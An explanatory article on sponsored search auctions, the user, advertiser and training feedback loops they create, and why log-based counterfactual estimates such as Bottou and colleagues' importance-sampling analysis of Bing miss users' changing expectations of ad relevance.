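# How users' expectations of ad relevance feed back into clicks, and how counterfactual analysis can account for it

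## Search advertising and the loops it creates

Search advertising is the sale of space on a search engine's results page to companies that want to reach people who are looking for something. It is the largest format of online advertising in the United States. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) puts US search advertising revenue at $114.2 billion for 2025, citing the Interactive Advertising Bureau. An automated system chooses the ads for each search, largely by predicting which ones the searcher will click, and it learns to predict from earlier searchers' clicks.

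Users also learn from the ads they see. Someone whom ads have repeatedly disappointed may stop looking at them, even the good ones, while someone who has found them useful may click more readily. So when a search engine changes how it selects ads, it also slowly changes how users respond to ads, and it uses those users' clicks to judge the change. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) treats this problem mathematically, using the ad system of Microsoft's search engine Bing as its example. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a version of the paper in 2013.

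### One query, from search box to payment

The *publisher* runs the search engine and sells the ad space. *Advertisers* write the ads and place bids. Each bid specifies the ad, a set of keywords, a rule for how closely a query has to match them, and the most the advertiser will pay for one click. *Users* type queries and sometimes click on an ad, which takes them to the advertiser's site. The advertiser normally pays the publisher only when a user clicks.

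Suppose a user types "cheap diamonds". The publisher's system first gathers the eligible ads, meaning those whose keywords match. For each one it estimates the probability of a click, given the query, the context (time of day, what the system knows about the user) and the position on the page. It then multiplies the bid by that probability:

rank-score = bid × estimated click probability

The result is roughly the most money the publisher could expect from showing that ad in that position. The system looks for the arrangement of ads with the highest total rank-score. Each position has a *reserve*, the minimum rank-score an ad needs to appear there, so a page may have no ads if none qualify.

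Reserves are highest for the *mainline*, the prominent block above the ordinary search results. Bottou and colleagues note that users are more likely to notice an ad there, which raises the chance of a click if the ad is relevant and the risk of annoyance if it isn't. The attention is very unevenly spread even within the block. In UK data from the first half of 2015, Microsoft's *How Ad Position can Impact Your Performance* (2015) put the first mainline ad's share of clicks at 67%, against 18% for the second and 7% for the third. (Some of that gap must come from the ads and not the positions, since the best-scoring ads get the best places.)

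In a simplified example with invented numbers, three advertisers compete in an auction where the mainline reserve is 0.06, the reserve for lower positions is 0.02, and position does not affect the click probability.

| Advertiser | Bid | Estimated click probability | Rank-score | Placement | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 5% | 0.10 | Mainline, first | $1.60 |
| B | $1.00 | 8% | 0.08 | Mainline, second | $0.75 |
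| C | $4.00 | 1% | 0.04 | Lower on the page | $2.00 |

The prices follow the *generalized second price* rule, under which each advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its ad in the same place. A only has to match B's score of 0.08, so it pays 0.08 divided by 5%, or $1.60. The mainline reserve is higher than C's score, so B has to meet the reserve and pays 0.06 divided by 8%, or $0.75. C has the worst placement and the highest price, because an ad that people rarely click needs a large bid to reach any threshold. Google's help page *Ad Rank thresholds* similarly warns advertisers that an ad can be relatively expensive even with no other ad beneath it.

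The mainline reserve affects both what users see and what advertisers pay. Raising it to 0.09 removes B from the mainline, although users were most likely to click B's ad, and increases A's price to $1.80.

Real systems no longer follow this scheme exactly. An advertiser can get an irrelevant ad over the reserve by bidding more, and a deceptive ad can collect many clicks while sending people to spam sites. Publishers responded by adding other terms to the score, meant to represent relevance or user satisfaction, and by discounting some bids. In his tutorial slides, *Computational Advertising & Causality*, Bottou (2013) admitted that he did not understand the combined effect of these adjustments, adding, "I have never met anyone who could explain them to me."

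The basic design is still in use. Google's *About Ad Rank* gives an example with seven ads scoring from 80 down to −35. Ads need to clear a threshold of 0 to appear anywhere and 40 to appear at the top of the page, so two appear at the top, two appear lower down and three don't appear. Microsoft still calls positions one to four the mainline and still sets a minimum for entry. According to Microsoft's *What is "ad position"?*, text ads no longer run in the sidebar on Bing's own pages, as they did when Bottou and colleagues wrote. App stores sell search ads in a similar way. The store in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) ranks apps by bid times a quality score, applies a reserve to that product and uses second-price payment.

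### The page as a chain of equations

Bottou and colleagues represented the sequence of events for a single results page as a *structural equation model*, so that they could reason about what a change would do. Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right, and the equations follow the order of events.

| Equation | What it describes | Does the publisher know the function? |
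|---|---|---|
| x = f₁(u, ε₁) | The user's intent u becomes a query and its context x | No |
| a = f₂(x, v, ε₂) | The query and the ad inventory v give the eligible ads a | Yes |
| b = f₃(x, v, ε₃) | The same two give the bids b | Yes |
| q = f₄(x, a, ε₄) | The scoring models produce scores q: click probabilities and reserves | Yes |
| s = f₅(a, q, b, ε₅) | The auction picks the ads and their positions, the "slate" s | Yes |
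| c = f₆(a, q, b, ε₆) | The auction sets the prices c | Yes |
| y = f₇(s, u, ε₇) | The user, seeing the slate, clicks or doesn't: y | No |
| z = f₈(y, c, ε₈) | Clicks and prices give revenue z | Yes |

The ε terms are independent sources of noise, so the same causes can have different effects. The last column, which matters most for what follows, shows which functions the publisher knows. It knows six of the eight because its own engineers wrote them. The other two describe how a user turns an intention into a particular query and how a user looking at a page decides to click, and the publisher has no specification for either.

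The user's intent u and the ad inventory v never appear on the left side of an equation. Such variables are *exogenous*, meaning that their causes are outside the model. They can still move together, because some of those causes may affect both. For example, both users and advertisers worry about their budgets as the end of the month approaches.

Drawing an arrow from each cause to each of its effects turns the equations into a *causal graph*. No arrow runs directly from the scores q or the prices c to the clicks y, because users never see either. A score can affect a click only by changing which ads appear and where. Because causes come before their effects, the arrows can never form a loop.

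In this notation, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the publisher changes a *scoring parameter* θ, which is any setting of the ad system under its control, such as a weight in the click model or a threshold for showing ads. This replaces f₄. For any past query, the publisher can then rerun f₅ and f₆ to work out exactly which ads the new setting would have shown and at what prices, provided the bids stay the same. It cannot rerun f₇, because if the new slate differs from the old one, there is no record of how the user would have responded to it.

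### Why ask about the past

Publishers still want to know how the system would have performed with a different setting during a period for which data already exist. This is the *counterfactual question*, and an answer worked out from those data is a *counterfactual estimate*. Performance can mean revenue, but Bottou and colleagues often use *click yield*, written Y, the average number of ad clicks per results page. More clicks usually benefit both the advertiser and the publisher, while more revenue per page may just mean higher prices.

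The obvious alternative is to test the change on live users. The publisher randomly splits its users into two groups, runs the old system for one and the new system for the other, and compares the results. This method is sound in principle, and publishers use it constantly, but engineers have to build the whole modification before anyone learns whether it was worth building. Bottou said it then takes two weeks to get a significant result, and a couple of months if the test is meant to detect user fatigue. Traffic is also limited, because hundreds of experiments run on the same search engine at once. These problems are worse for a learning algorithm, which has to compare far more settings than anyone could test on live users.

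Experiments still take time, even with better computers. To learn what happens when an Android app store shows more ads per search, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan ran a 66-day experiment on 10% of the store's users, over five million people, comparing six settings of one parameter.

Logs can narrow down what deserves a live test. In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) used old auction records to cut 19 candidate rules for setting reserve prices to two. Their records came from display advertising, where publishers sell impressions rather than clicks, but the reasoning carries over. They caution that the analysis holds every bid fixed, whereas real bidders would react, so its estimate is not the effect the publisher would see after a launch.

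Estimates from search logs have the same weakness on the user's side. They normally rely on the isolation assumption, which is that what happens on one results page does not affect any other page in the data.

### Three loops

Loops appear only across a sequence of pages, not in the graph for a single page. Bottou and colleagues copy the graph for every page a user visits and add arrows from the ads and clicks on one page to the user's intent on the next. Every arrow still points forward in time, but the publisher's choices on one page now affect the user intent it responds to on later pages.

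In the *user feedback loop*, the ads shown affect the user's experience, which in turn affects their later behaviour. Suppose the person searching for cheap diamonds clicks the top ad and lands on a spam site. The next week, they search for a hotel and scroll past the mainline, skipping a good hotel ad they would otherwise have clicked. Each page contributes very little, and the accumulated effect reportedly takes a few weeks to become measurable. The app-store experiment found what looks like the same effect. Going from one ad to six raised revenue per user by 43% and cut daily engagement by up to 2.2%, and among users who saw at least four ads per search, engagement got worse over time. The worsening matters because a page crowded with ads could lower engagement from the first day without users learning anything. However, engagement is not the same as willingness to click on an ad, and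 the two need separate evidence.

In the *advertiser feedback loop*, the clicks an advertiser gets and the prices it pays affect its later bids. When the higher reserve raised advertiser A's price from $1.60 to $1.80, A may have found that its diamond sales no longer covered the price of its clicks, and lowered its bid. A lower bid changes the rank-scores and rivals' prices in every later auction A enters. Advertisers can respond quickly, and Bottou reported that the most active ones on Bing changed their bids every 15 minutes.

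In the *training feedback loop*, the ads shown affect which clicks are recorded, and those clicks are used to train the next version of the click model. Bottou illustrated this with a crude model that ranks ads higher if they share a word with the query. For "cheap diamonds", it ranks "cheap jewelry" and even "cheap automobiles" above "engagement rings", although in his example users would click the rings ad 9% of the time, the jewelry ad 7% and the automobiles ad 2%. The system therefore never shows the rings ad for that query and records no clicks on it, so retraining on those records cannot correct the mistake.

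The user loop and the training loop both pass through the same clicks. A user may fail to click because the ad was bad or because earlier ads discouraged them from looking, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

These feedback loops complicate even a simple decision, such as whether a publisher should raise its relevance threshold so that an ad has to fit the query better before it can appear. Bottou discussed this case near the end of his tutorial. The publisher shows fewer ads and immediately loses money. Users then see better ads, may come to expect them, and may click more often on the ones that remain, possibly enough to make up the loss. Advertisers will adjust their bids in time, and he thought the bids could rise or fall, since advertisers would be getting fewer clicks from more interested people.

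If the ads that the stricter threshold removes had brought in 4% of all clicks, users would have to click the remaining ads about 4.2% more often for the click yield to recover. The publisher can estimate the 4% from its logs. But whether users will click that much more often depends on how relevant they come to expect ads to be, which Bottou and colleagues call anticipated relevance, and every click in the logs came from a user whose expectations had formed under the old threshold.

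## Estimating performance from logs when users are assumed not to react

The publisher has no formula for how users decide to click, but it has a record of many millions of such decisions. After trying something similar with Bing data, Bottou and colleagues warned against estimating a new system's performance by finding logged pages that happen to look like the ones it would produce and counting the clicks on them.

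### What an ordinary log gets wrong

They were considering whether the click model should use the attractiveness of the first mainline ad as a new input when predicting clicks on the second. They took two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of traffic, one where the top ad's estimated click probability, q₁, was below 15% and one where it was 15% or more. They compared how often users clicked the second ad in each group, then split both groups by the second ad's own estimated click probability, q₂.

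| Clicks on the second ad | All pages | q₂ low | q₂ high |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| q₁ high | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, the second ad does better below an attractive top ad, but it does worse when pages with a low q₂ and pages with a high q₂ are considered separately. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. The likely cause is the user's intention. Someone who wants to buy something is more likely to click on any ad, and the system gives higher estimates for the searches such people make, so q₁ and the clicks rise together even if neither affects the other. A hidden common cause like this is a *confounder*. Splitting by q₂ removes some of its influence, but Bottou and colleagues couldn't tell how much, or whether another hidden cause would reverse the result again.

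The gaps are also small for groups of this size. None of the three would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, so the table works better as an illustration of the trap than as evidence about second ads. (There is separate evidence that ads on the same page affect each other. Nabi, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Interference in Sponsored Search Advertising*, found statistically significant effects of this kind on Bing.)

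Randomisation removes confounding. If a random number generator partly determines the scores, the random part is unrelated to what the user wanted. Any correlation between that part and the clicks must then come from its effect on the ads shown on the page.

### Reweighting what did happen

Statistical estimates also need many independent trials, which the isolation assumption provides. Bottou and colleagues assume that each page's pair of user intent u and ad inventory v is drawn independently of other pages from one fixed, unknown distribution. They borrowed the name from thermodynamics, where an isolated system exchanges nothing with its surroundings.

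Under that assumption, the probability of everything that happens on a page, written ω for short, is a product of nine factors. One is for the intent and inventory that start the chain of equations. The other eight are for its eight steps, and each gives the probability of an effect once its direct causes are known. Two of them matter most here, so the rest can go into a single term K:

P(ω) = K · P(q|x,a) · P(y|s,u)

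P(q|x,a) is the probability of scores q given the query x and the eligible ads a. The important factor here is P(y|s,u), the probability of the user's clicks given the slate of ads and the user's intent. K is the product of the other seven factors: P(u,v) for the intent and inventory, and one each for the query, the eligible ads, the bids, the slate, the prices and the revenue.

Now suppose the publisher had used a different scoring model. That replaces P(q|x,a) with some P\*(q|x,a) and leaves the other eight factors alone. Call the new product P\*(ω). The click yield under the old system is the average of y over P(ω), and the one the publisher wants, Y\*, is the average of y over P\*(ω). Multiplying and dividing by P(ω) turns the second average into one over the old system's pages:

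Y\* = ∫ y P\*(ω) dω = ∫ y [P\*(ω) / P(ω)] P(ω) dω

The eight unchanged factors appear in both the top and the bottom of the ratio, so they cancel. With n logged pages, the estimate is

Y\* ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P\*(qᵢ|xᵢ,aᵢ) / P(qᵢ|xᵢ,aᵢ)

*Importance sampling* weights each logged page by how much more or less likely the new scoring system would have been than the old one to produce the page's scores. The publisher built both systems, so it can calculate every weight without knowing how users decide to click.

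Suppose, using invented numbers, that the publisher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 pages to choose between a mainline reserve of 0.06 and one of 0.09. The 500 pages with the lower reserve get 60 clicks and the 500 with the higher reserve get 40, for an overall click yield of 0.10. Without showing any new pages, the publisher can estimate what the yield would have been if the system had used the lower reserve 80% of the time. Pages with the lower reserve get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated yield is (1.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40)/1,000 = 0.112.

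The log has to contain some randomness. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when it doesn't, as in an ordinary auction where the ad with the highest score always wins. If the old and new systems are both deterministic, a logged page gets a weight of 1 when both choose the same ad and 0 otherwise. The estimate for the new system then can't exceed the old system's performance, however good the new system is. The paper's remedy, developed at the Korean internet company NAVER, treats the competition as random. It estimates how likely an ad with a given score was to beat the other ads it might have faced, and uses that in place of the missing probability.

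### Too little exploration and too little data

Weights can get very large. If the old system in the example had used the higher reserve on only one page in 1,000, and the proposed system would use it on half of all pages, each page with the higher reserve would have a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500. A log of 10,000 pages would contain about ten such pages, and one extra click on any of them would raise the estimated click yield by 0.05, half of its true value.

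Bottou and colleagues deal with this by *clipping*. They choose a maximum weight R and set every weight that reaches it to zero, which throws those pages out of the estimate. (They set R equal to the fifth largest weight in the data, and concede in a footnote that the theory calls for choosing it before looking.) Throwing pages out makes the estimate too low, but by an amount they can bound. Let Ȳ\* be the clipped version of Y\*, let W̄\* be the share of the new system's pages that fall in the part they kept, and let M be the most clicks a page can receive. Then

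Ȳ\* ≤ Y\* ≤ Ȳ\* + M(1 − W̄\*)

This range, widened slightly because W̄\* has to be estimated from the data, is the *inner confidence interval*. In the lopsided example, clipping removes all the pages with the higher reserve, so W̄\* is one half. If the lower reserve gives a click yield of 0.12, the clipped value is 0.06. With at most one click per page, the true click yield lies between 0.06 and 0.56. The range is this wide because the old system rarely tried the higher reserve. More data of the same kind won't narrow it, so the publisher has to change the experiment.

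The *outer confidence interval* covers the sampling error in estimating Ȳ\* from a limited number of pages. Its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pages, so if this is the wide interval, the publisher can narrow it just by collecting data from more pages.

Limiting the weights can greatly reduce error. Yeom and colleagues tested three versions of their estimator on simulated auctions. The typical error in the predicted change in click rate was 356 percentage points with raw weights, 20 after they divided by the sum of the weights, and 5 when they also capped the largest 1% of weights.

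The confidence intervals on these estimates also need checking. The advertising company Criteo released a log of 103 million ad impressions, with the probability of each choice its system had made. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used it in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* to test whether importance weights average 1, as they should for any new system. For a system that picked products at random for two-product banners, the weights averaged 0.931, with a 99% interval of plus or minus 0.048, which excludes 1. The problem was worse for banners with more products, which have far more possible arrangements.

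### The Bing experiment

Bottou and colleagues tried the method on Bing's mainline reserves. For each page, their modified system drew a random number and multiplied all the mainline reserves by

m = ρ · exp(−σ²/2 + σε), with ε from a standard normal distribution

This is a *log-normal* multiplier. It is always positive, its mean is ρ, and σ sets its spread. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0.3, the average reserve did not change, and 95% of the multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The experiment ran for five weeks and collected 22 million results pages.

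The estimate of what would have happened with reserves 18% lower, for example, weights each page by the probability density of its multiplier when ρ is 0.82, divided by the density when ρ is 1. A page that drew a multiplier of 0.7 gets a weight of about 1.6, and one that drew 1.3 gets about 0.4. Repeating the calculation for other values of ρ produced curves for the number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page. The inner intervals widened sharply once the curves went beyond the range of multipliers tested in the experiment. Revenue was the noisiest of the three, because a few very competitive queries command high prices.

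The publisher can use the same log to answer questions nobody had in mind when collecting it, such as whether a search for "car insurance" should have a different reserve from a search for "common cause principle". To answer this one, the publisher only has to let ρ depend on the query when calculating the weights.

They also found a way to get more precise estimates from the same pages. Users see the slate but never the reserve, so two multipliers that lead to the same page have the same effect on clicks. The weight can therefore compare the probability of the *slate* under the two systems, instead of the probability of the exact multiplier. For example, the three diamond advertisers from the earlier auction had rank-scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04. With a base reserve of 0.06, any multiplier from about 0.67 to 1.33 puts the first two in the mainline and leaves the third out. For the 18% reduction,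 weights based on the multiplier would range from 1.8 down to 0.4 across pages that look identical to the user, while weights based on the slate are 0.89 for all of them. On the Bing data, using slate-based weights visibly narrowed the inner intervals and extended the range of reserves for which the estimates were usable.

To check the estimates, Bottou and colleagues ran a second bucket of traffic of equal size during the same five weeks, with the mainline reserves lowered by about 18%. The results matched the estimates closely, which is strong support for the method's arithmetic. A third bucket ran the normal system, to measure the effect of the randomisation. This bucket showed slightly but significantly fewer mainline ads per page than the randomised one, and clicks and revenue did not differ significantly, so the randomisation did little harm.

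### The factor that does not cancel

The derivation uses the isolation assumption at one particular point. Here is the argument with its steps separated:

1. The weight contains only the factors that differ between the old system and the new one.
2. P(y|s,u) drops out because it is the same under both. Given the same ads and the same intent, a user is just as likely to click whichever system chose the ads.
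3. But a user's willingness to click also depends on anticipated relevance, written ḡ, which past ads have formed. The full factor is P(y|s,u,ḡ).
4. If the new system ran for long enough, and its ads were noticeably better or worse, users would come to expect something different, ḡ\*. The factor would then be P(y|s,u,ḡ\*).

If all of this holds, the correct weight for performance after users have adjusted is

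[P\*(q|x,a) / P(q|x,a)] × [P(y|s,u,ḡ\*) / P(y|s,u,ḡ)]

and importance sampling supplies only the first bracket. The publisher can't calculate the second one. It describes how people click when they hold expectations that nobody in the log held, and the click function was one of the two the publisher never knew. (In Bottou and colleagues' own diagram of the user loop, earlier ads change the intent u of later searches. On that reading P(u,v) is the factor that shifts, and it fails to cancel in just the same way.)

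Steps 1 and 2 rest on mathematics and an assumption, while steps 3 and 4 are claims about people. The size of the problem depends on how strongly users respond to the quality of past ads. If they don't respond at all, the second bracket equals 1 and the estimate needs no correction for user reactions.

In the coin-toss example, using the lower reserve 80% of the time had an estimated click yield of 0.112. But a lower reserve lets weaker ads into the mainline. If users gradually notice and become 5% less likely to click on any given page, the true yield is 0.95 × 0.112 = 0.1064, so the improvement over the original 0.10 is about half what the publisher expected. Collecting more data would narrow the interval around 0.112 without accounting for the users' reaction.

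Neither confidence interval captures the error from assuming that users do not react. The outer interval reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of pages, while the inner one reflects how rarely the old system tried the relevant reserves and covers only the variable that the publisher randomised. If the publisher had also treated expectations as a variable, and every user in the log held the old ones, the log would contain no pages from the situation of interest. W̄\* would be zero, and the inner interval would run from 0 to M, the full range of possible answers.

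### Why the check on Bing could not catch it

Real users saw pages with lower reserves in the 18% bucket, but the bucket isn't a direct test of this because Bing assigned each page to a bucket separately, without regard to who was searching. Someone who made thirty searches in those five weeks could easily have seen pages from several buckets, and they brought the same learned expectations about ads to all of them.

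So the users in the 18% bucket were the same people, with the same ḡ, as those in the randomised bucket. They had seen pages with the lower reserves only now and then among ordinary pages, not continuously for five weeks. The second bracket in the formula equalled 1 by design, and the estimate would have matched the measurement just as closely whether users react strongly to ad quality or not at all.

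Bottou and colleagues say they randomised by page to match the isolation assumption. Testing the assumption would require assigning users, rather than pages, to groups and keeping them there while their expectations changed. Five weeks might not be long enough, since *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) cites online advertising experiments in which user behaviour took several months to settle.

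This problem differs from confounding. In the Simpson's paradox table, the user's intention created a link between scores and clicks that the scores did not cause, and randomising the scores breaks that link. A change in users' expectations, however, is an effect of the scores, and it shows up later and on other pages. When a publisher randomises page by page, this effect spreads evenly over every bucket, so comparing buckets cannot detect it.

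### A correct answer to a narrower question

Bottou and colleagues exclude reactions from their question. They ask how the system would have performed with other reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". In practice, changing the reserves would have caused reactions, but a counterfactual question can suppose that the reserves changed and nobody reacted. The method estimates the *direct effect* of the change, meaning its effect while users' expectations stay as they were. With enough data and exploration, that estimate is correct.

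The direct effect is often what a publisher needs. Many changes barely affect the relevance of the ads, so users have little to react to. Even when a change does affect relevance, the direct effect should be close to what the publisher will see in the first days after launch. The long-run estimate later in the same paper starts from the direct effect and adds a term for users' reaction. Bottou and colleagues advise keeping the assumption that users don't react "under constant scrutiny" by tracking proxies for user satisfaction, such as relevance ratings from human judges.

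Problems arise when people use the direct effect as a forecast, which is hard to avoid because they usually ask about the past to decide what to do next. When Bottou and colleagues use these estimates to choose a parameter for the future, their guarantee holds only if the isolation assumption stays valid after the switch. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) makes the same point about standard log-based estimators in general. They estimate how a system would have performed in the past, and using that estimate as a prediction is valid only if the distribution of outcomes for a given context and action stays constant over time.

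The resulting errors also don't average out. The stricter relevance threshold discussed earlier removes ads that receive 4% of all clicks. Unless users immediately shift those clicks to the remaining ads, an estimate from logs will show a loss, however much better users would later come to think of the ads. A looser threshold gains clicks immediately, and the estimate leaves out the damage to users' expectations. If users learn from ad quality as Bottou and colleagues suppose, a publisher that relies on these estimates alone will keep drifting towards showing more ads.

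### Newer estimators, same assumption

Researchers now usually call this kind of work *off-policy evaluation*, where a policy is any rule for choosing what to show. The methods have changed a lot since the Bing experiment. Large ad systems chain together so many models, filters and auctions that engineers often can't calculate the probability of showing a given page, so they can't use plain importance sampling. The assumption about users has barely changed, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists it among the field's central assumptions under the name *consistency*, which means that the outcome in a given context depends only on the action taken in that context.

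*Genie* (Bayir, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes Microsoft's own alternative, a simulator that reruns Bing's real auction code on logged queries and bids with the new settings, then predicts clicks on the resulting pages with a model trained on past logs. It was running more than 10,000 jobs a year at the time. In a comparison over five tuning periods, its predictions of click yield for the following period were off by 0.37%, against 0.39% for importance sampling. It did better on prices, where the auction code matters more. But both methods make the same error of ignoring user feedback, because importance sampling cancels the click factor and Genie predicts it with a model learned from users who had the old expectations.

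The live test of a new policy in the same paper shows how hard it is to detect errors caused by assuming that users don't react. Click yield rose by 0.14%, while Genie predicted 0.07% using logs from the same days and 0.04% using logs from the week before. Bayir and colleagues attribute the worse prediction from older logs to changes in user and advertiser behaviour over time. Such drift could happen without any change to the ads. The test lasted three days, which is far too short for users to learn much from the new policy.

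*Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation* (Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a model trained to predict clicks, with extra weight on logged ads that the new ranking models would show either more often or less often than the old one. The weighting made the predictions more consistent across the seven variants in a completed live test. The paper states that the probability of a click, given the context and the ad, is "assumed to be independent" of which ranking model chose the ad. The NAVER estimator also treats a click as a function of context and ad only. In a two-week live test, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in click rate 92.9% of the time, against 78.6% for a simpler method (with one estimate per day, that would be 13 days out of 14 against 11). This is useful for deciding which models to test live, but two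 weeks is again a short time in which to see users' expectations change.

*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these papers, also accounts for its errors most carefully. Its error bound has three parts: the click model's mistakes on ads like those in the log, the share of a new system's ads that the log hardly covers, and the limited size of the sample. The second and third correspond roughly to the inner and outer intervals. No part covers a change in users, and the paper lists as a limitation that the outcome of showing an ad must not depend on the system that picked it.

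Malmir and colleagues go on to suggest that, for large datasets, the offline result can be trusted if the log covers the new system's ads well, and that a live test should be run if it doesn't. But good coverage doesn't rule out a change in users' expectations. A slightly lower reserve produces pages almost identical to those in the log, so it would easily meet the coverage condition, yet months of slightly weaker ads might change what users expect. Even a small change could matter. In Malmir and colleagues' test on live traffic, five candidate systems were so close that the estimated winner beat the runner-up by only 0.15% on average. A shift of a few tenths of a percent in users' willingness to click could reorder them if it differed between candidates.

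Some researchers have relaxed the isolation assumption, but not in the way needed to study user learning. Nabi and colleagues allowed ads on the same page to influence each other but ruled out any influence between pages, arguing that page views belong to particular queries and are separated by time and space. This simplification is reasonable for studying layouts, but it excludes user learning, which happens between pages.

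In *Impression Share Prediction*, Malmir, Nassif and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a new ranking model at Meta would divide its impressions among types of ad. Competing models draw on the same advertisers' campaign budgets, so what one model spends affects what the others can show. In the first hour after a new model appeared, a standard predictor did 20.5% worse than guessing the historical average, because its budget data still reflected the previous model. A predictor that also used the last two hours of budget history did 22.1% better than the historical average. Stale user expectations create the same kind of problem, but they are harder to correct for because Meta can't look them up as it can the remaining budget.

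That difference also limits how much better statistics can help. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* notes that efficient methods can estimate long-term effects from short random changes, provided the data include every state through which those effects pass. For user feedback, that state is what each person expects from the next ad, which search logs don't record.

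## Anticipated relevance as a model parameter

Search logs don't record what people expect from ads, but a modeler can still represent that expectation with a symbol and reason about it. Bottou and colleagues did this in a July 2013 preprint of their paper, a revision of the September 2012 version. They added two quantities to their chain of equations for a results page.

*Measured relevance*, written g, is a score for how well the displayed ads fit the query. It depends on the query and the slate, and publishers can obtain it from the ratings they already collect from human judges.

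The other is *anticipated relevance*, written ḡ, the average ad relevance a user expects based on past experience with the service. Each of the K users has their own value, from ḡ₁ to ḡ_K. The click probability, previously P(y|s,u), becomes P^ḡ(y|s,u). Two people who want the same thing and see the same ads can now have different click probabilities because their experiences with earlier ads differed.

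The overall click yield is then an average over users:

Y(θ, ḡ₁, …, ḡ_K) = Σ p_k Y_k(θ, ḡ_k)

Here Y_k is the click yield on user k's pages and p_k is the share of all pages that go to user k, so heavy searchers count for more. The average relevance G weights each user's G_k by the same p_k.

Just after the publisher changes the scoring parameter θ, every ḡ_k is out of date. The model assumes that expectations eventually catch up with what the system delivers:

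ḡ_k = G_k(θ, ḡ_k)

Bottou and colleagues call this state an equilibrium. They further assume that all users respond alike, so a given rise in anticipated relevance adds the same amount to anyone's click yield. They also assume that a user's expectations don't affect how relevant their ads are, which reduces the right-hand side to G_k(θ). They describe this second assumption as convenient but not necessary. They leave out people who stop using the search engine. With these simplifications, they derive a short formula for the long-run effect of a small change in θ.

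The version that Bottou and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2013 drops this model. It keeps a parallel analysis of how advertisers adjust their bids, but leaves the analysis of the user loop to future work. Bottou's tutorial that year likewise works out only the advertiser loop and describes the user loop in words.

The choice may reflect that users' reactions are harder to predict than advertisers'. If advertisers maximise the value of their clicks minus what they pay, a publisher can use auction data to work out how they would react to a change. There is no comparable principle for predicting how a disappointed user will react, so the publisher has to measure the reaction. The preprint outlines an experiment for this but reports no results from one. The user model is therefore an untested sketch, and its usefulness depends on what ḡ means and how well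 the model's assumptions hold.

### What the number stands for

The diamond shopper in the earlier example landed on a spam site and, a week later, scrolled past a good hotel ad. Several quantities affect whether such a user clicks, and some are easy to confuse with ḡ.

| Quantity | What it describes | In the hotel search | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated relevance, ḡ | What this user expects of the search engine's ads in general | Lower than before the spam site | Experience with ads over many pages |
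| Intent, u | What the user wants from this search | A hotel room | Each new search |
| Click estimate, q | The system's prediction of how likely a click on this ad is | High | New inputs or retraining |
| True relevance of the ad on screen | How well this ad serves this search | High | A different ad or query |
| Tiredness | Boredom with one particular ad | None, since the user has never seen this ad | Each repeat of the same ad |

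Intent is the hardest factor to separate from ḡ, because both affect the user's willingness to click on every ad on the page. But intent varies with every search, while expectations change slowly in response to past ads. Someone who badly wants a hotel room tonight can still distrust ads, and will still distrust them tomorrow when searching for something else. Giving expectations their own symbol separates them from intent in the model.

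The publisher's system produces the click estimate q, which can be accurate for how people usually respond to this hotel ad and still be wrong for this person. Measured relevance g is meant to score the true relevance in the fourth row, but it can be wrong, as misleading ads show. The publisher can overcome tiredness by showing a different ad, but a user with low anticipated relevance would ignore the new ad too.

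### Cases that strain the definition

Some people trust shopping ads but distrust health ads. Suppose a user splits their searches evenly between the two subjects, and relevance averages 0.8 for the shopping ads and 0.2 for the health ads (invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1). Their ḡ is 0.5, which is lower than what they expect from shopping ads and higher than what they expect from health ads. If the publisher raises the relevance of the health ads to 0.4, ḡ rises to 0.6 and the model predicts more clicks on both kinds of page, although the user would click more only on health ads.

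The predicted total can still be right if the user is equally responsive on both subjects, because a rise of 0.1 on all pages then adds as many clicks as a rise of 0.2 on half of them. But suppose that each full point of anticipated relevance adds 0.10 clicks per shopping page and only 0.02 per health page, and that anticipated relevance rises only on the health pages. A model with a single ḡ would use the average, 0.06, and predict 0.006 extra clicks per page, while the true gain is 0.002. Assuming that all users respond alike can cause the same kind of error when the people whose ads improve most are unusually responsive or unresponsive.

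Bottou and colleagues mention possible refinements, including several relevance signals and separate clusters of users. A publisher could model each user's expectations of ad relevance separately for shopping and health. It would then have to estimate more quantities, none of which it can observe directly, from the same amount of data.

A new user has no past experience with the service, so strictly speaking they have no ḡ. In practice they arrive with some expectation, perhaps from another search engine, which need not equal G_k. They are out of equilibrium until they have seen enough ads, and a fast-growing search engine always has many such users.

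Another problem is that a publisher often recognises a browser or an account but can't tell who is using it. Two people who share a computer look like one user, whose average expectation may match neither person's. One person with a phone and a laptop may look like two users, each with half the history. This does little harm once expectations have settled, because the average expectation on a device still matches the average relevance delivered to it. It does more harm when the publisher tries to observe how users learn, because it then compares the ads that disappointed one person with the clicks of another.

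Misleading ads are the most damaging case. A judge who sees only the query and the ad may give it a high score, while a user who clicks ends up on a spam site. In the model, a higher g leads to a higher ḡ, so a publisher that let in more of these ads would predict that users would become more willing to click, when they would actually become less willing. More data of the same kind can't correct this error.

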